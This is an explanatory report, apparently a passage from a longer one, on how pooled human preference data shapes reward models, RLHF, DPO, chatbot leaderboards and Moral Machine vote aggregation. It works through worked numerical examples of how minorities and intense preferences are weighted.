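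With more options, the fit can recover some of the intensity of students' preferences. Suppose the chatbot has ten possible answers to a question about paying for college. The richer students rank the answer without grant information just one place above the answer with it, while the poorer students rank the grant answer first and the other one last. For every hundred students, the richer ones give the answer without the information 80 extra wins, and the poorer ones give the grant answer 20 × 9 = 180. The fit now favours including the information, even though 80% of students prefer to leave it out. The underlying property, according to Stanford's chapter, is that a Borda comparison of two options depends on how many others each person places between them. That number is a crude measure of intensity, because eight slightly different wordings of the same mediocre answer would raise it as much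 as eight real alternatives.

Preference models should not always give intense preferences their full weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it "could be quite dangerous" to cater to the people whose preferences are most extreme. Suppose 1% of users are devoted to one college and want the assistant to recommend it to every applicant. If each of them gains 100 points from this and everyone else loses one, average utility rises by 0.01 points, so a chatbot that maximised average utility would recommend the college to everyone. A Bradley–Terry fit would ignore these users, for the same reason that it ignores the students who need grants. A developer who wants to protect one group but not the other can't tell need from fanaticism by utilities alone, and has to judge what the preferences are about.

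### Giving each answer a spread of scores

Since comparisons can't always reveal average utility, Siththaranjan and colleagues aim for something more modest, which is to warn developers when hidden context is affecting the data. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a whole distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the model predicts

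P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread is meant to represent variation due to hidden context, not uncertainty due to a shortage of data, so it needn't disappear as the dataset grows.

They first tried the method on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. The rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so their average utility still equaled their number. An ordinary fit closely followed the Borda scores. It undervalued the options above 0.8, which have the highest average utility but win only about half of their comparisons. Distributional preference learning correctly gave these options a large spread.

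For a more realistic test they used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. For half of the dataset the annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the less harmful one. The instructions become hidden context when a developer trains one model on both halves. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured its effect with a version of r², the explained-variance measure from regression:

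r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's distribution)

A value of 1 would mean that the text of the prompt and reply accounts for all the variation in scores. At lower values, hidden context could explain more of the variation.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
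| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The measure fell clearly, to 0.53, when the data mixed two objectives, even though the model wasn't told which objective each label reflected. But Siththaranjan and colleagues had first made the objective harder to work out. In the original dataset, most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness half, so a model could infer the objective from the prompt and adapt to it. They therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data with the opposite objective. The drop shows that the method can detect a strong conflict that the researchers deliberately hid, but it doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler one.

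A low r² also doesn't identify its cause. It could come from two sets of instructions, differences between rich and poor students, or annotators who often change their minds. There is also no fixed threshold at which a developer should start to worry. The two versions of the method give different estimates of how much variation the helpfulness data leave unexplained (11% or 37%), so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing datasets under the same version.

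The company can't use this method to learn that the grant information has the higher average utility, because the theorem about identical data applies to every method that uses only comparisons. With two answers and an 80% win rate, the normal version fits perfectly whenever the gap between the means is 0.84 times the combined spread, √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²). A gap of 1 with a spread of 1.2 therefore gives the same predicted choices as a gap of 10 with a spread of 12. In both cases the answer without the information has the higher mean, because with normal distributions the answer that wins more often always does.

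*Diverging Preferences* tested the normal version on real annotators' choices, to see whether it could identify pairs of answers on which they strongly disagreed. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The normal version scored 0.549 on one dataset and 0.573 on another. It was also worse at predicting which answer annotators preferred, with an accuracy of 53% and 57%, compared with 65% and 68% for ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on the same labels. The researchers then changed its training to use ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and to allow one annotator's judgments of two similar answers to be correlated. This restored the accuracy and raised the detection scores to 0.615 and 0.582, which are still far from reliable.

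Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers read through the answers with large spreads. They also propose a more automatic method, in which a cautious developer can rank answers by a low percentile of their scores instead of the mean, which penalises answers with a wide spread. They tested this on 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary preference model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32% of pairs when they ranked replies by the mean, but in only 13% when they used the first percentile, and it remained equally good at recognising helpful replies to harmless prompts.

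Caution works there because the harmful replies are the divisive ones, but in the admissions example, poorer students need the divisive answer. Suppose the normal version learned the true averages and standard deviations, which are 2 and 4 for the answer with grant information and 0.8 and 0.4 for the answer without it. The first percentile of a normal distribution is about 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, so the two answers would score about −7.3 and −0.1, and the cautious chatbot would leave out the grant information.

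## One reward model for all users of a chatbot

The students in the admissions example always picked the answer that was better for them. Real people sometimes pick the worse one, and they do so more often when they care less. Their mistakes therefore show something about how strongly they feel, but pooling everyone's choices preserves only part of that information.

Suppose answer A is one point worse than answer B for 70% of a chatbot's users and four points better for the other 30%. The average gap is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = +0.5, so A is better on average. If nobody made mistakes, A would win only 30% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the 70% pick A 26.9% of the time and the 30% pick it 98.2% of the time, which gives

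pooled P(A over B) = 0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.982 = 48.3%

The mistakes have raised the win rate most of the way to one half, but it is still only 0.483. The fitted gap is ln(0.483 / 0.517), or about −0.07, so training would wrongly push the chatbot slightly towards B.

Noisier users would have produced a better result. If every gap were half as large, at −0.5 and +2, A would win 52.9% of comparisons and get the higher score. The logistic curve is almost straight for small gaps, so the average choice probability closely tracks the average gap.

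### How much users can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how badly real users can fare when a developer trains a chatbot for the "mythical user", the invented person whose scores best fit the pooled choices. They put each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function. Here β measures how consistently people choose, whereas in the admissions example it measured how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. At β = 5, a user choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the worse one 0.7% of the time.

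The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all possible populations, of the ratio

best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

when the method has unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what they might have had. The idea comes from voting theory, where voters usually make no mistakes and reveal only which options they prefer. In that setting the Borda rule has infinite distortion. Noisy choices make a finite guarantee possible.

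If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

however many users there are. This is close to β/2 when β is large. The proof uses the evenly balanced population from the start of this report. At β = 5, for example, 19.9% of users could value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair then splits exactly evenly, so the data give no hint that A is special. But A has an average utility of 0.20, and every other option has 0.08. With many options to choose from, a method that can only guess will nearly always miss A, and its users get about 2.5 times less than they could have had.

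RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher than this minimum. When the developer sets no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the starting model, RLHF selects the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the minimum. For large β, it is also at least about β, or twice the minimum.

| β | Chance that a user picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
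|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers rarely let a chatbot drift that far, usually because they want to keep its language fluent and stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model. Limiting the drift can make the worst case much worse. The following example is a numerical version of the one in Gölz and colleagues' proof, with β = 5.

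| | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.7% |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.6% |
| Answer C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |

Suppose workers compare each of A and B with C about 150 times as often as they compare A with B. Almost everything the reward model learns about A and B then comes from their rare wins against C. B wins slightly more often because it has a few devoted supporters. The model therefore scores B higher than A, even though people who compare the two directly choose A 70% of the time.

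This error is harmless if the chatbot can learn to give C, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never produces C and the limit on drift keeps C rare, training can do little except move the chatbot from A to B, and users get an average utility of 0.04 when 0.19 was available. In a similar example with β = 10, users' average utility is several hundred times lower than it could have been. Gölz and colleagues prove that this factor grows exponentially with β in the worst case, and that it has no upper limit if the developer can choose which answers to pair.

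The example depends on C being common in the comparisons but rare in the starting model. This mismatch disappears if workers compare answers from the starting model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Later results may also be more favorable to RLHF, judging by the title of a 2026 paper that Halpern and colleagues cite, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

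### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed a method that does reach the minimum, called Nash learning from human feedback. It treats training as a game between two players who each choose a mix of answers, and it uses no scores. A player's payoff is the share of comparisons their answers win minus the share they lose. The chatbot learns a mix that no other mix beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. If one answer beats every other, the mix is that answer alone. If three answers form a symmetric cycle, the chatbot gives each of them a third of the time. Any limit on drift applies to both players.

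The proof that this works is short. Since no permitted mix beats the Nash mix, the mix with the highest average utility doesn't beat it either. The Nash mix must therefore win at least half of its comparisons against that best mix. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the logistic curve also satisfies

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(¼u − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β

The ¼ is the slope of the curve at its centre, and ℓ is its average slope between the centre and β. Taking u as a user's utility from the Nash mix and v as the same user's utility from the best mix, and averaging over users and answers, gives

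0 ≤ ¼ × (average utility of the Nash mix) − ℓ × (average utility of the best mix)

The best mix is therefore at most ¼ / ℓ times as good, and this ratio is the minimum from the previous formula. At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099 and the ratio is about 2.53. RLHF's limit is the square of this ratio because its proof uses the inequality twice. RLHF picks an answer based on its record against the whole field of answers, so the proof uses the inequality once to compare that answer with the field and once to compare the best answer with the field.

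A better guarantee doesn't mean a better result for every population. In the example with the 70% and the 30%, Nash learning also gives B, because B wins 51.7% of comparisons. With the three answers of 100, 300 and 600 words, it picks the 100-word answer, which beats both of the others but has the lowest average utility. The loss there is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, where β is 10, the 100-word answer has an average utility of 0.6 and the 600-word answer has 0.7. The ratio is 1.17, while the guarantee allows a ratio of up to 5.

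### Measured losses

Distortion describes the worst possible population, so it doesn't show how much typical users lose. Measuring that requires people's utilities as well as their choices. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings from a public coffee tasting in which 3,369 people scored the same four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and used Nash learning to choose a single mix of coffees for everyone. They then checked the mix against the ratings of people whose comparisons they hadn't used.

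The experiment covered six overlapping groups: the whole population and five groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For whichever group did worst, the best mix was on average 1.28 times as good as the one Nash learning produced. Serving the four coffees equally often would have given a ratio of only 1.12, because Nash learning raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several of the groups. The 1.28 is reassuring because the simulated tasters never made mistakes, a case in which the theory puts no finite limit on the ratio. But every mix, including the best one, had to stay fairly close to equal shares, which limits how large the ratio can get.

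Shirali and colleagues took real chatbot answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and relabelled the choices as if three invented, equally common types of user had made them. One type preferred long conversations, another preferred short ones, and the third preferred something in between. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Neither experiment measures how much real chatbot users lose, but both suggest that ordinary losses are much smaller than the worst cases.

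### Why average utility is the usual target

So far the standard of success has been average utility, but a developer might prefer to help the worst-off user, or to maximize the product of users' utilities, which a single very low utility would greatly lower. Shirali and colleagues prove that choices don't contain enough information for either target. Adding ten points to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, so a target that depends on such additions can't be determined from choices, even with unlimited data.

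| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 1 | 3 |
| Second user | 5 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 2 |
| First user with ten points added | 11 | 13 |
| New sum | 16 | 15 |
| New lowest utility | 5 | 2 |

The sum is higher for A both before and after the addition. The lowest utility is higher for B before the addition and for A after it, although both users would still make exactly the same choices. The product also switches, from B (6 against 5) to A (55 against 26). Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of users' utilities always gives a consistent ranking. Their result covers targets that score each answer using only users' utilities for that answer. The Borda score isn't a counterexample, because it also depends on the other answers.

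John Harsanyi reached the same formula in 1955 from different premises. He assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites this theorem to justify average utility as the aim of training.

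The two results measure strength of preference differently, so they support each other less than they seem to. Harsanyi's utilities reflect the risks a person would take to get a better outcome, while Bradley–Terry utilities reflect how consistently a person chooses. Someone might pick the same answer every time but be willing to risk nothing to get it. The answer with the highest total Harsanyi utility may therefore not have the highest total Bradley–Terry utility.

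Neither result determines how much each person's preferences should count. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally because they think unequal weights need a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They regard a chatbot trained on the right average as a tool for making decisions, not as a representative of its users, and they think nobody should use it to find out what a population collectively wants.

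### Which answers people compare

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead. In ordinary RLHF, an answer's score determines how much more likely the answer becomes during training. DPO works backwards, inferring an answer's score from how much more likely training has made it. If training has doubled the chance of one answer and left another's unchanged, the first has the higher implied score. DPO adjusts the language model until these implied scores fit people's choices.

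With pooled data, the implied scores rank answers by Borda score, as a reward model's scores do. An answer's Borda score depends on the answers it is compared with, so the ranking also depends on which answers the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for half the users | 6 | 1 | 4 |
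| Utility for the other half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

B has the highest average utility and narrowly beats A, winning 50.2% of their comparisons. But A wins 57.5% of its comparisons with C, while B wins only 52.0%. If C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, and A and B share the rest equally, the reward model ranks B first. If C makes up 4%, it ranks A first, even though C is nobody's favourite and no user's preferences have changed. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change the ranking.

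Shirali and colleagues measured how common this is using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated the utility of each option for different groups of respondents, then calculated how pooled comparisons would rank the options. In 306 questions, or 20%, they could change the ranking by sampling some options more often than others, and in 136 of these the top option changed. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough.

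One survey question was about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With even sampling, pooled comparisons ranked the third of the four options highest, though it was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The fourth option, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. The respondents were describing themselves rather than judging a chatbot's answers, so the 20% figure doesn't transfer directly to RLHF, but the example does show that the problem arises with a real population's disagreements.

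### Getting closer to the average

Shirali and colleagues give another proof that average utility can't, in general, be inferred from anonymous choices, and their proof also covers people who make mistakes. If we multiply everyone's utilities in any population by 100, then add people who are indifferent between all the answers until they make up 99% of the population, the average utilities stay the same, but every pooled win rate is now between 49.5% and 50.5%. With larger multipliers and more indifferent people, the choices of any two populations become indistinguishable from coin tosses, even if the populations differ in which answer has the higher average utility.

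Even if a developer knows only which pairs of choices came from the same person, it can estimate how much people's utility gaps vary and use that estimate to partly correct the fit. In a small simulation, Shirali and colleagues found that this correction moved DPO towards the answers with the highest average utility.

If the developer has one labeller from every type of user, it can do better still by keeping only unanimous verdicts. Suppose a panel of ten matches the mix of users in the opening example, with seven having a gap of −1 and three a gap of +4. Under the Bradley–Terry rule the labellers' odds multiply, so the odds of all ten picking A rather than all ten picking B are e^(−7 + 12) = e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Unanimous panels nearly always choose the answer with the higher average utility, but this panel would agree only about once in 10,000 attempts.

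Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method like DPO that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In their test with three types, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. They suggest that fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

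Aouad and colleagues keep the data anonymous. Their sign estimator relies instead on users' tastes being symmetric around the average, so that for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. These differences cancel out, so two answers with the same average utility split the choices evenly, and an answer with a higher average wins more than half the time. The developer then needs to know only whether each win rate is above or below 50%. Normally distributed tastes, a common assumption in economics, meet the symmetry condition.

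An ordinary fit can still go wrong when tastes are symmetric, because the model is also fitted to the size of each win rate. Aouad and colleagues show that, when differences between answers are normally distributed, the fit weights each person's tastes by the average of p(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of picking one answer over the other. On a given pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time.

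They overstate their result when they conclude that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. Under their own assumptions, a person's weight falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference, so that person's influence levels off rather than falling to zero.

The sign estimator changes only how the developer trains the reward model. It trains the model to score the chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, whatever the size of the gap, rather than to match win rates. Aouad and colleagues tested this on 43,834 pairs of answers with 200 personas, simulated by giving a language model real people's survey responses. A standard reward model ranked the two answers differently from the personas' average utility on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator did so on about 8%, even though nobody had made the personas' tastes symmetric. But the personas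 were fairly alike. On a typical pair, two of them differed by only about ten percentage points in their chance of choosing an answer.

Symmetry fails when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. In the opening example, 70% of users have a gap 1.5 points below the average, and the other 30% have a gap 3.5 points above it. B wins slightly more than half of the comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the ordinary fit does. The sign estimator would also leave out the grant information in the admissions example.

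### Ranking chatbots by anonymous votes

The same problem arises with the Arena leaderboard, which Gölz and colleagues discuss under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard ranks whole chatbots instead of answers, using a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's votes. This assumes that each chatbot has one level of quality for all visitors, although they write their own prompts and want different things.

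Gölz and colleagues define a chatbot's usability as its average utility for a random visitor with a random prompt. Their results for RLHF without a limit on drift apply directly. When β is large, the top-ranked chatbot could have only about 1/β the usability of a lower-ranked one.

In a milder case, chatbot A might be four points better than chatbot B on the 30% of prompts that involve programming, and one point worse on everything else. A is more useful on average, but it ranks below B by 0.07, or about 12 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A separate ranking for programming would show A's strength, because Arena records the prompts. If the 30% were instead people with unusual tastes who typed the same prompts as everyone else, a breakdown by prompt would not show that A is better for them.

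Arena also shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others, so that it can place them more quickly. As in the example with answers A, B and C, showing one chatbot more often can change the order of two others. For some ways of choosing pairs, Gölz and colleagues find no limit to how much less usable the top chatbot could be. They don't estimate how inaccurate the actual leaderboard is, and they leave open whether another rule, such as counting how many rivals each chatbot beats, would do better.

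Arena could instead link each visitor's votes, since Shirali and colleagues' correction needs only pairs of choices by the same person. But each visitor casts few votes, usually on their own prompts, which nobody else has voted on.

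## The averaged voter of the Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine website in 2016. Unlike Arena, it gave all its visitors the same kind of choice, so researchers could fit a separate model to each visitor and average the models instead of pooling the choices first.

A session on the website consists of 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. In one, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions, made by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

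The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. In dilemmas between young and old, this means that roughly one in four choices spared the old, even though the preference for the young was one of the strongest in the data.

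### One model for each voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a way for a car to use such choices in an emergency. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described each outcome by 23 features of the group that would die: whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 types of character, and the total number of characters.

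The method has four steps. The first is to collect the comparisons, and the second is to fit a preference model to each voter. The model gives every feature a weight, and an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The researchers used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but has a normal curve in place of the logistic one:

P(voter picks x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

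Here β, the preference vector, lists the voter's weights, and x and z list the features of the two outcomes. Suppose a voter gives each man killed a weight of −1 and each girl killed a weight of −1.5. Killing two men scores −2 and killing one girl scores −1.5, so the voter would sacrifice the girl about 69% of the time.

In the third step, the researchers average the voters' vectors. If a second voter has weights of −1 and −4, the average weights are −1 and −2.75, and the averaged model sacrifices the two men. The second voter gets their way because their preference is stronger. In the last step, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues average in advance because a car has only a split second to decide and can't consult a million models.

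An outcome's score under the average weights is the mean of its scores under each individual's weights. If the individual models are accurate, this method therefore ranks outcomes by average utility. In the earlier example with the 70% and the 30%, it would choose answer A, whereas the pooled fit chose B.

But 14 choices are too few to determine 23 weights, since many sets of weights would fit the same person's choices equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this step on simulated voters with only ten features. The fitted models led to the right winner in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% with 100. They accept that their real voter models may be inaccurate but expect much of the noise to cancel in the average. That is reasonable for random errors, but averaging doesn't remove errors that most visitors share.

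They also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step, because with a single Thurstone–Mosteller model, the highest-scoring outcome is a winner under all the common rules, including Borda and Copeland. However, the rules agree only because the third step has replaced 1.3 million different voters with noisy copies of one average voter. Borda and Copeland can pick different winners when applied to the original voters, as they did in the earlier example with a 60% and a 40% group.

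To check how much the averaging changed, the researchers compared the averaged model's decisions with a Borda vote among the individual models. The two agreed on 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. The vote used the fitted models rather than the people, so fitting errors could affect both sides. High agreement also doesn't show that people with minority preferences do well, because both methods can overrule the same people.

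### Two groups and the vector between them

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging affects a minority. They imagine a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same preference vector. Both groups' vectors have length 1, so they can differ only in direction. The angle between them measures disagreement, from 0 degrees, where the groups agree on everything, to 180 degrees, where they agree on nothing.

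The difference between a dilemma's two outcomes is also a vector, and each group prefers the outcome that lies further in the direction of its own vector. Feffer and colleagues assume that this difference is equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose vectors are φ degrees apart then disagree on φ/180 of dilemmas, so groups 90 degrees apart disagree on half of them.

The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at some angle ψ from the majority's. It disagrees with the majority on a share ψ/180 of dilemmas, and in all of these it sides with the minority. The minority's share of disputed cases is therefore

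ψ / φ, where tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and α is the minority's share of the population. For a 20% minority at 90 degrees, tan ψ is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which makes ψ about 14.0 degrees. The minority wins 14.0 / 90, or 15.6%, of disputes. At 150 degrees, tan ψ is 0.1 / 0.627, ψ is about 9.1 degrees, and the share falls to 6.0%.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they dispute | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
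|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% | 39.8% |
| 60° | 33% | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| 120° | 67% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority wins a smaller share of the dilemmas it disputes as its disagreement with the majority grows. Out of 1,000 dilemmas, a 20% minority at 90 degrees to the majority disputes 500 and wins 78. At 150 degrees, it disputes 833 and wins 50.

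This happens because the average vector ranks outcomes by average utility. A group outnumbered four to one wins a dispute only if its score gap is more than four times the majority's. At 90 degrees, the two groups care about different things, so some dilemmas matter a lot to the minority and hardly at all to the majority. At 150 degrees, they care about much the same things but want opposite outcomes, so these lopsided cases are rare.

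Counting wins can therefore understate how well the minority does. If each disputed case is weighted by the minority's score gap, a 20% minority at 90 degrees wins about 24% of what it has at stake, more than its share of the population. At 150 degrees it wins only about 5%. The minority still does better under averaging than it would under a separate majority vote on each dilemma, because the 80% would win every dispute.

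Feffer and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming uniform groups, dilemmas spread evenly in all directions, and vectors of equal length. Real groups are not uniform, and the Moral Machine website built many of its dilemmas around a particular trade-off, such as age or sex. Voters who choose more consistently also have longer vectors, which gives them more influence when Noothigattu and colleagues average the vectors as fitted. If a 20% minority had vectors twice as long as the majority's and at 90 degrees to them, it would win 29.5% of disputes.

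The worst results also require sharply opposed groups, and the website's data show little sign of these along demographic lines. Awad and colleagues compared visitors by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and found that none of these reversed any of the nine preferences. There might still be a minority that doesn't match any of these categories, such as people who think a car should never consider age.

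### How a group can gain by misreporting

So far both groups have reported their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any vector of length 1 and prove that the majority can always make the average exactly match its own true preferences, whatever the minority reports.

With a 20% minority at 90 degrees, the majority does this by reporting a vector tilted 14.5 degrees from its true one, away from the minority. The minority pulls the average sideways by 0.2 × 1, and the majority pulls it the other way by 0.8 × sin 14.5°, which is also 0.2. The two pulls cancel, and the minority's share of disputes drops from 15.6% to zero.

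The minority can also gain by misreporting if the majority stays honest. When their true vectors are 150 degrees apart, the minority does best by understating its disagreement and reporting a vector about 104 degrees from the majority's. This raises its share of disputes from 6.0% to 9.7%. Understating helps because a vector that points almost directly against the majority's mostly shortens the average, and only the average's direction affects decisions.

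If both groups respond to each other, they may reach an equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group can improve on alone. The majority then wins every dispute, because otherwise it could change its report and do better. An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

180° − sin⁻¹(α / (1 − α))

which is about 165.5 degrees for a 20% minority and 138 degrees for a 40% minority. Beyond this angle, when the majority tilts away from the minority's pull, the minority does better by pulling from the other side. The majority then has to tilt the other way, and the reports never settle.

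Strategic misreporting is unlikely to have affected the Moral Machine's data. Visitors answered dilemmas rather than choosing a vector, and they would have needed to know the other side's size and views to skew their answers usefully. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals with this information would misreport even without coordinating. But one person in a million can barely move the average, so few would have much reason to try. The result is more relevant to a system with a few dozen voters who know each other's positions, or to an organised campaign.

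### What proportional influence would require

A natural standard is that 20% of the voters should decide about 20% of the disputed cases. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) makes this precise for a series of decisions in which each voter approves one or more options. Suppose there are n voters, and some group agrees on an option in k of the decisions. If the group has at least ℓ × n/k members, then at least one member must approve the chosen option in at least ℓ decisions.

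For example, if 100 voters make 50 decisions and 20 of them always agree, at least one of the 20 is guaranteed to approve of ten decisions. If the 20 agree in only half of the rounds, the guarantee is five. The guarantee covers every possible group, so nobody has to list the minorities in advance. But other members of a group can get less, unless everyone in the group approves exactly the same options.

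Choosing the most approved option each time can't meet this requirement, because the same 80 voters would outvote the same 20 in every round. A proportional rule has to take other rounds into account. Sequential Phragmén, which Chandak and colleagues study, counts each win against the voters who supported it, so voters who have won less so far have more weight later. It satisfies a somewhat weaker version of the requirement and can make each decision without knowing the later ones, as a car would have to.

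They tested such rules on the Moral Machine data. Because 13 answers per person are too few to model an individual accurately, they fitted a model to each of 197 countries and used the models' predictions as the countries' votes. For comparison, they fitted a combined model to 100 samples from every country. In 84 of 100 rounds, the combined model chose the same option as a rule that picked the option with the most votes. The five proportional rules they tested spread approval more evenly and left the less satisfied countries better off.

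The combined model pooled choices instead of averaging vectors, so this result doesn't directly test Noothigattu and colleagues' method. It is still evidence that equal amounts of data from every country would not produce a proportional blend of their views. Chandak and colleagues chose options on which countries disagreed, because preferences were usually very similar on randomly chosen options. A car facing ordinary dilemmas might act against the same countries' preferences less often.

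Using countries as voters also hides disagreement within them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives each of 137 countries a single vector of 24 weights. Under either scheme, a person who disagrees with most of their compatriots has no voter of their own, however fairly the rule treats countries.

Feffer and colleagues discuss a simpler method, random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. If it makes a new draw for each dilemma, a 20% minority wins 20% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Chandak and colleagues note that under any proportional rule that doesn't use chance, some voters can sometimes gain by lying. The usual objection to random dictatorship is that it leaves too much to luck, which is a serious drawback when the decision is about who dies.

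Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. This removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

### Authority over people who disagree

Noothigattu and colleagues defend their approach as a substitute for ethical principles that people have not agreed on. Philosophers have long argued over such dilemmas, but a car with failed brakes still has to act. The researchers would use the averaged model only when no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no legal rule could settle it. If society later agreed on a principle, engineers could add it, and the model would apply only to the remaining cases.

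Awad and colleagues make a more practical argument for consulting the public. Even if ethicists agreed on what cars should do, people who rejected their answer might refuse to buy the cars or to accept them on the roads. This is a good reason to find out what people think, but it doesn't show that the most popular answer is right, and they say that policymakers need not adopt it. They mention the German ethics commission's 2017 rules for automated driving, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, although most visitors to the website preferred to spare the young.

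Noothigattu and colleagues also quote an argument by Conitzer and co-authors that combining many people's moral views may produce a better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works if people are trying to answer the same question and sometimes get it wrong. But a voter who thinks a car should ignore age hasn't necessarily made a mistake about how much a child's life should count. Averaging treats this view as an error to cancel out, but the number of people who disagree with it doesn't show that it is one.

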